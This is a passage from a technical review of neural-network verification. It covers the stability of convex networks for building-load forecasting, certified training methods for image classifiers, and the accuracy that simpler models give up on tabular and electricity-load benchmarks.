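They didn't run their verification program on the building models, although the inputs are well suited to it. Four of the eight inputs are the sine and cosine of the hour and of the day, which put 23:00 close to 01:00. A fifth marks weekends and holidays. These five inputs have only 288 possible combinations, because there are 24 hours and 12 kinds of day (two weekend days, five ordinary weekdays and five weekday holidays). For each combination, the verifier has to search only over temperature, sunshine and wind speed. With three inputs, 70 gates create at most 57,226 linear pieces,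 few enough to list one by one. A verifier that lets the sines and cosines vary independently has a harder search and may report a worst case that matches no real hour.

### Stability on two public datasets

The third experiment is the only one that uses the verification program. Pallage and Lesage-Landry trained convex networks on two public datasets, one on the strength of concrete and one on the energy efficiency of buildings. They varied the maximum number of neurons from 2 to 24 and the strength of the penalty from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁴, and computed L_δ for every combination. Pallage gives the lowest and highest values over each grid:

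| Dataset | Penalty | Mean absolute error | L_δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Lasso | 5.37 to 13.2 | 0 to 757 |
| Concrete | Wasserstein, ℓ1 | 5.35 to 12.9 | 31.7 to 771 |
| Concrete | Wasserstein, Euclidean | 5.29 to 13.4 | 0.0003 to 757 |
| Energy | Lasso | 0.62 to 9.23 | 0 to 5.04 million |
| Energy | Wasserstein, ℓ1 | 0.70 to 6.44 | 34.4 to 5.04 million |
| Energy | Wasserstein, Euclidean | 0.70 to 9.20 | 0.002 to 5.04 million |

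The error was lowest with many neurons and a weak penalty, but L_δ tended to fall as the penalty grew. Accuracy and stability therefore traded off, even within this family of simple models. With many neurons and a medium penalty, Pallage and Lesage-Landry found a "sweet spot" where the error was low and stability was high.

An L_δ of five million is far too large for a model whose average error is in single digits. The paper attributes it to weak regularisation and, in part, to converting the results back from rescaled units. The random gates probably contribute too. Two gates can agree on almost all the training data, and training can then give them huge weights that cancel out. An input that switches only one of the two leaves a huge weight uncancelled. Tests on ordinary data would not reveal this, so the experiment shows why verification is useful. It also counts against the idea that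 convex training produces stable models by itself.

The ℓ1 results match a weakness in the theory. Once every weight lies between −1 and 1, shrinking the weights further no longer lowers the ℓ1 penalty, so a larger radius does not encourage smaller weights. Lasso and the Euclidean version brought L_δ to zero or close to it, while the ℓ1 version never got below about 32 on either dataset, even at a radius of 10,000. An engineer who needed a tolerance of 10 would have had to use another penalty. An L_δ of zero is not a good result either, because the model then gives the same prediction for every input.

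Some networks were much less stable than others of similar size. On the concrete data, this was true of the networks with 6 neurons under all three penalties. Pallage and Lesage-Landry suspect that the random gates, which they kept the same for all three, were the cause. If so, the draw of the gates can matter a great deal for verification. They used a single random seed throughout this experiment, so it doesn't measure how much L_δ varies between draws. "Low stochasticity" would require that variation to be small.

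The study compared convex networks only with one another and set no tolerance that a model had to meet. It did not run the same check on the deep network or on an ordinary ReLU network of the same size. It therefore did not test its claim that such models are more likely to pass verification. The experiment does show that an engineer can compute L_δ for small networks of this kind and can usually lower it by raising the penalty.

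### Outlier filtering, open data and control

Pallage extends the work in three directions. The first is a filter that removes outliers before training. To test a record, the filter compares the dataset without it to the dataset without another record chosen at random, and repeats this many times. If the sliced Wasserstein distance between the two datasets usually exceeds a threshold, the filter labels the record an outlier. A faster version measures only the distance between the two removed records.

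Pallage tested the filters on six public datasets with added noise, using convex networks without any penalty. The fast filter had the best average ranking score, but using no filter gave the lowest error on two datasets. On the concrete data, errors ranged only from 5.89 to 6.16 across all methods. The experiment didn't include the WaDiRo-SCNN, so it doesn't show whether robust training reduces the need for such a filter.

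The second contribution is an open dataset with the hourly consumption of 197 customers around three Montréal substations, from January 2022 to June 2024. It contains real faults, including an impossible reading of 32.2 MWh in one hour. Pallage's first benchmark on it, a Gaussian process, has average errors of 18 to 41 kWh depending on the substation. Other researchers could use this dataset, unlike the private building data, to compare the WaDiRo-SCNN with a well-tuned deep network.

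The third is a proposal for control, without experiments. In model predictive control, a program uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first steps and then plans again. If the models are shallow convex networks, the planning problem becomes a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per gate and time step. Planning 24 hourly steps ahead with two networks of 20 gates each would need 960 of these variables.

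Pallage suggests using L_δ as a safety margin in such a plan. If the output must stay between y_min and y_max, the program plans for a narrower range:

y_min + L_δ ≤ f(x) ≤ y_max − L_δ

With limits of 0 and 100 and an L_δ of 30, the plan has to stay between 30 and 70. If L_δ is above 50, no plan is possible, so Pallage proposes recomputing L_δ for inputs close to the current state, where it may be much smaller.

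The margin covers errors in the inputs, such as those from a slightly inaccurate sensor, but not errors in the model, because L_δ compares the network's outputs only with each other. If the network predicts 60 and the true output is 110, the plan breaks the limit however small L_δ is. A controller would also need a bound on the gap between the network's predictions and the real system, but the error bound for the WaDiRo-SCNN limits only the average error.

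## Training deep networks so that they can be verified

The WaDiRo-SCNN results do not show whether a utility needs a simple model. It could instead keep a deep network and train it to be easier to verify. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers. They report clean accuracy, which is the share of unchanged test images the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, which is the share a verifier proves it will classify correctly under every permitted pixel change. A permitted change of 2/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can move by up to 2.

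### Sparse weights and stable neurons

Verifiers lose most of their time branching on unstable neurons, so training can help by leaving fewer of them. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, tried this on small classifiers of handwritten digits, using an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They began with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its training images, and added one change at a time. These are the results for a pixel change of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

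| Training | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.2% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 99.0% | 82.2% | 22 s |
| + removal of weights below 0.001 | 99.0% | 89.1% | 12 s |
| + removal of ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.9% | 91.6% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.7% | 94.3% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers 100 images with an hour for each, and the others cover 10,000 with two minutes for each. Most of the speed-up came from penalizing the weights, which engineers already do for other reasons and which barely reduced accuracy.

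The stability penalty in the last row adds a term for every neuron:

−tanh(1 + u · l)

Here l and u are the limits on the neuron's weighted sum. With l = 1 and u = 3 the neuron is stable, and the term is close to its minimum of −1. With l = −2 and u = 2 the neuron is unstable, and the term is close to +1. Training therefore pushes both limits to the same side of zero.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty reduced accuracy more. For a pixel change of 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7.1% to 20.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. Later methods have far surpassed these figures.

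Pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, helps verification more when it removes neurons than when it removes weights. Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gave three verifiers ten minutes for each of 19 or 20 problems. On a digit classifier with 112 hidden neurons, the tools solved none of the problems. After pruning to 27 hidden neurons, they solved 18 of 19, 16 of 20 and 20 of 20. Deleting 90% of the weights instead left all 112 neurons in place, and the tools solved only 8, 5 and 14. Each neuron adds a yes-or-no variable to the program, and that variable usually stays when only some of the neuron's weights are removed.

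The pruned 27-neuron network was easier to verify, but it was less accurate (95.1%, compared with 98.2% before pruning) and withstood a simple attack on only 17% of test images, compared with 32%.

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, simplify a trained network more carefully. One layer at a time, they find the weights with the smallest absolute sum that keep every validation image in its class and switch the same neurons on and off as before. Fixing the on-off states turns the search into a linear program, for the same reason that fixing activation patterns makes training a shallow network convex. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, a fast, incomplete verifier proved robustness to a pixel change of 0.02 for 74.5% of 200 test images, up from 13.5% before the simplification.

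The simplified networks were also more robust. On a smaller classifier, Baninajjar and colleagues ran an exact verifier 1,800 times, once for each pair of image and wrong class. It proved robustness in 41 cases for the original network and 1,237 for the simplified one. In 269 cases it proved that the simplified network was robust and the original was not, and the reverse never happened. The method lowered accuracy by three points on networks that detect epileptic seizures and did not lower it on networks that detect irregular heartbeats. These results support the idea that simpler models are more likely to pass verification, although these simple models started out as trained deep networks.

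In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of unstable neurons without computing limits on the neurons' values. For each training image, their program searches for a nearby image that changes those values most, and penalises the difference. It measures the difference by cosine similarity because a count of switched neurons has no useful gradient for training. They trained a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters for a pixel change of 0.3. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 46.3% of 1,000 images robust to a change of 0.2, compared with at most 2.3% for networks trained with the stability penalty or either of two kinds of adversarial training. All four networks had a clean accuracy of about 99%.

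At a change of 0.3, however, the verifier proved nothing for any of the four networks. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on interval bounds, which has reached certified accuracies of about 94% for changes of that size.

### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains a network using the fastest calculation in a verifier. For each training image, it takes the range of values each pixel can have under the permitted changes and computes an interval that contains every score the network could then give each class. It calculates the loss from the lowest score in the correct class's interval and the highest score in every other class's interval. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so if training makes it small enough, the same intervals prove that the network is robust on that image.

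Accuracy suffers because interval bounds don't account for cancellation. If two neurons both output ReLU(x), and the next layer computes 10 times the first minus 9 times the second, then for x between 0 and 1 the result is x, which stays between 0 and 1. The interval calculation gives −9 to 10, which makes the network look 19 times more sensitive than it is. This error grows exponentially with depth. Interval training shrinks weights and switches neurons off until the intervals are narrow, which also rules out many accurate networks whose features partly cancel. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured 48.5% clean accuracy after interval training for 8/255, compared with 91.3% after ordinary training of the same architecture.

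Newer methods relax this pressure. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an attacked image. TAPS uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so that an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel. "Expressive" losses can move gradually from one bound to the other. The simplest of them, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) · loss under attack + α · interval loss

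The first term is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because an attack may miss the worst image. The second term is an upper bound. If the terms are 0.2 and 5, and α is 0.01, the training loss is about 0.25. This value is not a guarantee, so the proof has to come from branch and bound after training.

Two recent methods add a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has had only adversarial training. A student network learns to imitate the teacher while an interval term keeps the student verifiable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, in which the student imitates the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, in which the student imitates the teacher's class probabilities.

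The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10. EDAC is a strong form of adversarial training, and SortNet is a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit. All the others use the same seven-layer ReLU architecture, with up to 600 or 1,000 seconds of verification per image:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 89.2% | about 0% | 79.0% | about 0% |
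| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At 2/255, the newer methods recovered between 44% (SABR) and 59% (CC-Dist) of the clean accuracy that IBP loses. The standard-width network that Kaulen trained for the 2026 verification competition does better still, with 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed.

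Larger datasets remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, AD-CERT reached 40.1% clean accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy for a pixel change of 1/255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.6% and 14.1%.

Methods that add random noise do better on ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of 72.3% and a certified accuracy of 32.7% for a Euclidean distance of 1.5. Changing every colour value of a full-size ImageNet picture by 1/255 gives about that distance. But certificates based on random smoothing are probabilistic, so they are a weaker kind of guarantee.

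Certified training also seems to make verification results much less dependent on the random seed. De Palma trained the 2/255 network six times, and the 95% confidence interval for its certified accuracy was ±0.24 points. Le and Cao's digit classifiers were trained without this method, and their results varied by tens of points across seeds. The tasks and pixel changes differ, but this suggests that an engineer can get predictable verification results without a convex training problem.

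The benefit can extend to kinds of image corruption that were absent from the training data. Mao and colleagues tested digit classifiers on 15 of these. Certified training generally improved accuracy over ordinary training, but it failed on images with altered brightness. A network proven robust to small pixel changes therefore still needs to be tested on shifted data.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

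Training on linear bounds often doesn't produce better networks than training on intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. Jovanović and colleagues examined why in 2022 and called this the paradox of certified training. For example, CROWN-IBP uses linear bounds for the network's final output. In tests by Mao and colleagues, it reached a certified accuracy of 32.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 35.3% for plain intervals. It did slightly better than intervals at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

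Jovanović and colleagues trace the problem to optimisation. Training follows the gradient of the loss, so it works best if the loss changes smoothly with the weights. The line that bounds an unstable ReLU from below can have any slope between 0 and 1, and a common rule sets the slope to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. With l = −1 and u = 1.01, the line falls to −1 at its left end. If a training step lowers u to 0.99, the line becomes flat at 0, so the bound jumps although the network has hardly changed. The interval bounds for the same neuron are 0 and u, so only the upper one changes, by 0.02.

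Balauca and colleagues later made training with tight bounds more successful by smoothing the loss, which suggests that the tight bounds did not cause the earlier difficulty. Convex programs with too few activation patterns have the opposite problem, because the solver finds the exact minimum of a worse objective.

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) also uses tighter bounds. Its method encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, a shape that records how each input change moves each output, so the bounds account for effects that cancel each other. The method computes a gradient for every point of the zonotope, whereas IBP and SABR compute one gradient, for the worst output. The gradients are partly directed towards the zonotope's centre, so training shrinks the whole set.

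Their goal is a network that a verifier can check without branching. A single pass of a zonotope through the network gives the verdict on an image, and 10,000 digits take about half an hour, or 0.2 seconds each. The table shows clean accuracy and the share of images that this fast check proved robust:

| Task and pixel change | Set-based training | IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.8% / 95.9% | 97.8% / 95.6% | 97.9% / 92.8% |
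| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.9% / 37.8% | 46.5% / 36.8% | 54.2% / 40.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 16.7% / 0.02% | 9.6% / 2.9% | 13.7% / 3.7% |

These averages use only the best three of five runs. Set-based training kept more clean accuracy in every case, but on photographs the fast check proved few images robust for any method. On CIFAR-10 it proved 40% of images robust for SABR, compared with 63.6% for the SABR network of Mao and colleagues, whose verifier could branch, although the architectures also differ. Verifying without branching therefore seems practical for digits, but on harder tasks it seems to prove far fewer images robust.

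Koller and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants of their digit classifiers. The adversarially trained network had the lowest estimate, about 10⁸, although the fast check proved nothing about it. The estimate was about 3 × 10¹² for the set-trained network and 4 × 10¹⁷ for SABR. Such estimates can be far above the true values, but the networks may also be steep away from their training images, because certified training only controls them near those images. This matters for a forecaster because L_δ covers every permitted input. An engineer would have to train on boxes that cover the whole input range, including weather that the records don't contain, which is more realistic with eight inputs than with thousands of pixels.

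### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Another approach limits the steepness everywhere. If no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs, the whole network can't either, however deep it is. One way to achieve this is to keep each layer's weight matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates its input without stretching it. SortNet generalises a different kind of neuron:

output = max over i of |x_i − w_i| + b

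If every input changes by at most δ, the output also changes by at most δ. Each class score then changes by at most δ too, so the prediction can't change if the winning score leads by more than 2δ. Checking this takes one prediction and no search. For a pixel change of up to 8/255, a lead of 0.063 is enough.

If an engineer builds a forecaster by multiplying the output of such a network by K, L_δ is guaranteed to be at most K · δ for all inputs, even before training. Training can still fail to find an accurate network within that limit.

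SortNet has the best certified accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is far below EDAC's but close to the best among the methods that produce certificates. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations for changes of that size. At 2/255, SortNet is far behind, and on TinyImageNet its certified accuracy is 18.2%, ten points below AD-CERT's. Lipschitz limits work best when the attacker's budget is a Euclidean distance. LipNeXt, a 2026 design for that case, scales the approach to networks with billions of parameters, so even a very large network can be certified quickly if its structure provides the certificate.

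### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

The accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 can be split roughly into two steps. At 2/255, moving from ordinary training to EDAC lowers clean accuracy by two points, and moving from EDAC to AD-CERT lowers it by another ten. At 8/255, the two steps lower it by 12 and 25 points. The second step doesn't make the network more resistant to attacks. At 2/255, EDAC's network withstood strong attacks on 72.4% of images and AD-CERT's on 68.4%. With current methods, most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from making robustness provable.

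Whether a classifier can be both fully accurate and robust depends on the gap between the classes. Suppose the input is a single number, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1.1 to 2.1. A threshold at 1.05 classifies everything correctly, even if an attacker can move inputs by almost 0.05. If the attacker can move them by 0.2, inputs between 0.85 and 1.25 can be pushed across the threshold. Robust accuracy is then 85%, and no classifier can do better.

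Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed data on which the conflict is severe. One input matches the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Many other inputs are each weakly correlated with the label. With 10,000 of these weak inputs, each with a signal of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every input by 0.06 toward the wrong label reverses the signal, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack. They proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on such data has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

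Yang and colleagues (2020) replied that common image datasets aren't like this. In CIFAR-10, they found that any two images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a pixel change of 8/255 is about 0.03. Some function therefore classifies all these images correctly and robustly, and they proved that such a function can also have a modest local Lipschitz constant. They blame the trade-off on training methods, which fail to find such a function or to make it generalise. However, the existence of a good function doesn't show that any method can learn it from 50,000 images.

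Zhang and Sun (2024) were more pessimistic. They estimated that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 can't exceed 67.5%, close to the 66.0% of Kaulen's network. They based this on the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs could belong to more than one class. Requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood makes the classes overlap more, as in the one-dimensional example, and so raises this error.

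The estimated limit of 67.5% may be too low. Melis and colleagues trained a network without any interval term that withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 73.6% of test images. If the limit is right, AutoAttack must have missed successful attacks on about 6% of the images. The disagreement with Yang and colleagues comes partly from what each group measured. Distances between classes can be large in a finite dataset even if the classes overlap among all possible images, and nobody knows the true distribution of images.

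Some inputs seem to be hard for every method. Mao and colleagues compared six certified digit classifiers at a pixel change of 0.3. The verifier could not certify 452 of the 10,000 images for any of the six. If the classifiers failed independently, there would be almost no such images. The cause could be overlapping classes or a weakness of interval bounds, which all six training methods use.

Interval bounds have proven limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness specification about those points that intervals can't prove. But an earlier theorem by the same researchers shows that for any continuous function and any margin of error, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds accurate to within that margin, though the network may be huge. Tighter bounds have limits too. Baader and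 colleagues (2024) proved that if a method relaxes each neuron separately, no ReLU network can represent even the larger of two numbers with exact bounds on every box. Branch and bound avoids these limits but takes more computation.

For a forecaster, the unavoidable loss is easier to calculate. Suppose true consumption differs by D between two inputs at most δ apart, and the specification allows the forecasts to differ by at most τ. The error at one of the two inputs is then at least (D − τ)/2. If a one-degree drop in temperature adds 30 kWh and the tolerance τ is 10 kWh, one of the two forecasts must be wrong by at least 10 kWh. This bound applies to both simple and deep models. If the tolerance is larger than the actual change in consumption, stability need not reduce accuracy in principle.

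### Network size or training objective?

Teachers and students have the same layers and the same number of weights, so comparing them separates the effect of training from that of size. De Palma ran a verifier on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. It certified 1.2% of them for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. On TinyImageNet, it certified 17.4% for the teacher and 32.6% for the student. The teachers are much harder to verify, but they aren't necessarily less robust, since most of their failures may be timeouts.

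Certified training makes the network's function simpler without making the network smaller. Mao and colleagues sampled images near each test digit and counted the unstable neurons, meaning those that switched on or off. For a pixel change of 0.1, the interval-trained network had about a third as many as the network trained with EDAC. Complexity therefore still matters, but the number of linear pieces near an input measures it better than the number of weights does.

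With the same kind of training, larger networks are usually harder to verify. Liu and colleagues used their method on digit classifiers with 0.16 million and 1.9 million parameters. At a pixel change of 0.2, both withstood attacks on about 96% of images, but with two minutes per image, the verifier proved the small network robust on 92.2% of images and the large one on 46.3%. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern at a change of 0.3. Their larger network withstood attacks on 93.3% of images, compared with 92.1% for the smaller one, but the share of images proved robust was 59.6%, compared with 80.7%. Looser neuron limits in the larger network's training may explain part of that gap.

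The argument for simple models is therefore strongest against deep networks whose training ignored verification. It would be fairer to compare the WaDiRo-SCNN with a network trained for the same specification, but Pallage and Lesage-Landry didn't test one. Certified training should lower V, the effort of verification, and raise p, the chance of passing. But it raises T, the effort of tuning, because it can add about a dozen hyperparameters, and the newest methods also need a teacher for every model. For a utility with a thousand buildings, this extra work may be the stronger reason to prefer a simpler model.

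## How much accuracy simpler models lose on real prediction tasks

Certified training lowers accuracy because the model must be provably robust. Simplicity alone can also lower accuracy. Pallage and Lesage-Landry expect this second loss to be small. Their robust convex network matched a Gaussian process on the Montréal buildings, but that test did not include a deep network. Researchers have run much larger comparisons on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column an input, and a few on electricity load.

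### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. An interpretable model has a form restricted so that people can follow its computation. The argument mainly concerns structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Rudin writes that on such data, deep networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than short lists of rules or logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes.

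One of Rudin's examples is a project to predict power grid failures in New York City, which used typed trouble tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. When the data were held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance more by reading its models, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it.

Another example is a 2018 challenge by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and an additive model by Rudin's group won a prize. In a third example, three rules predicted rearrest as well as a commercial score that used more than 130 factors, but this is weaker evidence because, by Rudin's account, the score was not produced by machine learning.

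Interpretability and ease of verification don't always go together, but linear models, additive models and small decision trees have both. A shallow convex network with 70 neurons is much harder to interpret than any of these.

### Why many good models may include a simple one

Rudin's theoretical argument relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as all models f in a chosen class that satisfy:

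training loss of f ≤ lowest training loss in the class + θ

The engineer picks the tolerance θ. If the set is large, it probably contains models with other useful properties, including simplicity.

For example, suppose the best forecaster has an average absolute error of 10 kWh, and θ is 1 kWh. Any function that stays within 1 kWh of the best forecaster has an average error of at most 11 kWh, so it belongs to the set. If the best forecaster is a smooth curve that rises from 100 to 140 kWh as the temperature falls, a decision tree with 20 leaves can follow it in steps of 2 kWh. The tree stays within 1 kWh of the curve, so it is in the set.

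Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noise enlarges the set of models with near-best accuracy. Suppose the outcome varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 kWh, and a simple model is typically off from the true average by 3 kWh. Its root mean squared error is √(10² + 3²), or 10.4 kWh, which is 4% above the best possible. If the standard deviation is only 1 kWh, the same model has an error of 3.2 kWh, more than three times the best possible.

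The argument does not establish how simple the model can be. A step function of eight interacting inputs may need a separate step for every combination of their values. With five bands per input, that is 390,625 steps. Rudin accepts that linear models are often too simple and recommends sparse additive models and optimised decision trees instead. Finding the best model of either kind can be computationally hard.

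A more serious problem for certification is that the Rashomon set is defined by average loss. With 2,016 training hours and θ = 1 kWh, the set can include a model that matches the best model in all but one hour and is 2,016 kWh worse in that hour.

The set is difficult to measure directly, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb based on training several very different kinds of model. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple model may do just as well.

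### Fifty-one datasets

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, provide a good test of these ideas. They examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, and compared 16 kinds of model, most of them with 200 random hyperparameter settings each. Their benchmark measures how much a user could gain by switching to the best model for each dataset:

improvability = (model's error − best model's error) / model's error

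A model has an improvability of 50% if the best model makes half as much error. In 2025, average improvability was 30.6% for linear models, 14.4% for the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), 7.8% for the boosted-tree model CatBoost, and 6.4% for the best neural network. The EBM is an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of inputs. It closed about 70% of the gap between linear models and CatBoost, but the pair terms make it harder to verify because the verifier can no longer search each input separately.

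The differences in accuracy vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. This table, calculated from the errors that Erickson and colleagues report, shows how much lower the best single model's error was than that of each of three other models. Error is the root mean squared error for numerical outcomes and 1 minus the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

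| Dataset | Gap from linear | Gap from additive (EBM) | Gap from CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (German) | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| Home-equity loans (FICO) | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Health insurance expenses | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Concrete strength | 49% | 6% | 2% |
| Software defects | 19% | 15% | 11% |
| Diamond prices | 55% | 17% | 2% |
| Miami house prices | 56% | 22% | 2% |
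| Contaminants in hazelnut spread | 83% | 67% | 69% |

On the FICO data, the additive model's AUC was 0.799 and the best model's was 0.801, which confirms Rudin's example. Noise also partly explains why all the models are close on loan defaults and diabetes, while the simple models fall well behind on diamond prices and contaminants. Nobody can predict the first two very well from these inputs, and the other two are far more predictable.

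The software data are an exception to both the noise argument and the rule of thumb. Three kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks had AUCs between 0.746 and 0.753, but models pretrained on other tables reached up to 0.776. The similar scores of the first five methods may therefore reflect a shared weakness rather than a limit on the accuracy any model could reach.

The concrete data allow a rough comparison between the additive model and the shallow convex networks. The additive model's root mean squared error was 4.37. The lowest mean absolute error in Pallage's stability experiment on concrete was 5.29, and root mean squared error is never lower than mean absolute error, so the convex network's root mean squared error was at least 21% higher than the additive model's. The two studies tested on different samples, and the convex networks had at most 24 neurons. Still, the comparison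 suggests that a model can be simple to train but less accurate than other simple models.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) systematically reviewed papers that compared the two on real tabular data and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) recounts a comparison on 20 datasets in which seven additive models were competitive with five black boxes, including boosted trees and a neural network.

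### Small gaps and missed alarms

The hazelnut data show what a gap in accuracy can mean in practice. The AUC was 0.952 for the linear model, 0.976 for the additive model and 0.992 for the best pretrained models. These numbers look close. But suppose a factory sets its alarm so that 1% of clean samples trigger it, and the scores of clean and contaminated samples follow normal distributions with equal spread. The alarm would then miss these shares of contaminated samples:

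| AUC | Contaminated samples missed |
|---|---|
| 0.952 (linear) | 49% |
| 0.976 (additive) | 32% |
| 0.992 (best pretrained model in 2025) | 14% |
| 0.997 | 6% |

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the best models of 2026 exceed an AUC of 0.997 on this dataset. It also cautions that improvability inflates small differences between models that have nearly solved a task. That is a fair objection to ranking models by the average, but in a safety alarm these small differences can matter a great deal. Under the same assumptions, raising the AUC from 0.997 to 0.999 cuts the missed share from 6% to 2%.

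### Pretrained models without tuning

Prior Labs develops TabPFN, a large neural network trained on a huge number of synthetic tables. It takes the user's training rows together with the new row and makes a prediction in a single pass, without changing its weights. On the 51 TabArena datasets, version 3.5 had an improvability of 7.0% with its default settings. Tuned CatBoost had 16.3%, twice its 2025 value, mostly because the best models had improved. The gap between additive models and the best available model has therefore probably widened too.

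TabPFN weakens the argument that simple models are easier to tune. At the benchmark's median speeds, fitting TabPFN-3.5 to a thousand buildings with 2,016 rows each would take about an hour, compared with about a month to tune CatBoost separately for each building. But the pretrained model has 220 million parameters, and its forecasts depend on every training row. New data would change the function even though the weights stay the same, so the utility would still need a new proof every week. Verifying much smaller transformers, which use a related design, is already difficult.

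Pretrained models also do worse on some kinds of data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets and separates tests on random rows from two harder kinds. In a temporal test, all the test rows come after the training data. In a grouped test, they come from a source missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Pretrained models beat all the others on half of the datasets and at least matched them on another fifth, but fell behind on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. They also did worse on temporal data, though dataset size explained most of that.

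Version 3.5 has narrowed these gaps, according to Prior Labs, but tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large datasets. Prior Labs is reporting on its own product, and it also employs some of the researchers behind *Beyond IID*.

A smaller model can be more accurate than a bigger one. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the boosted-tree program XGBoost with the neural network TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records. XGBoost scored 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.792 on eICU, while TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759. Halving the depth of TabPFN-3 changed its scores by at most 0.003 on all eight datasets tested, so some of its complexity seems unnecessary for accuracy, although the halved network would still be hard to verify.

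### Electricity load

In 2023 Zeng and colleagues showed that single-layer linear models beat several transformers designed for long-range time-series forecasting on nine datasets, including one of hourly electricity consumption. Their best-known model, DLinear, splits past consumption into a smooth trend and a seasonal remainder, predicts each with a linear formula and adds the results. Because every step is linear, the forecast for any future hour is a weighted sum of past readings, and an engineer can verify it with the formulas for linear models.

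PatchTST, a transformer published the same year, overtook the linear models on most of these datasets. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) reports that time-series transformers outperform established methods. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) favours pretrained models for energy data.

The most relevant result for the utility is about commercial buildings. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study in which TimesFM, a pretrained forecaster given some additional training on building data, beat every model trained from scratch. So simpler models probably lose some accuracy on this task.

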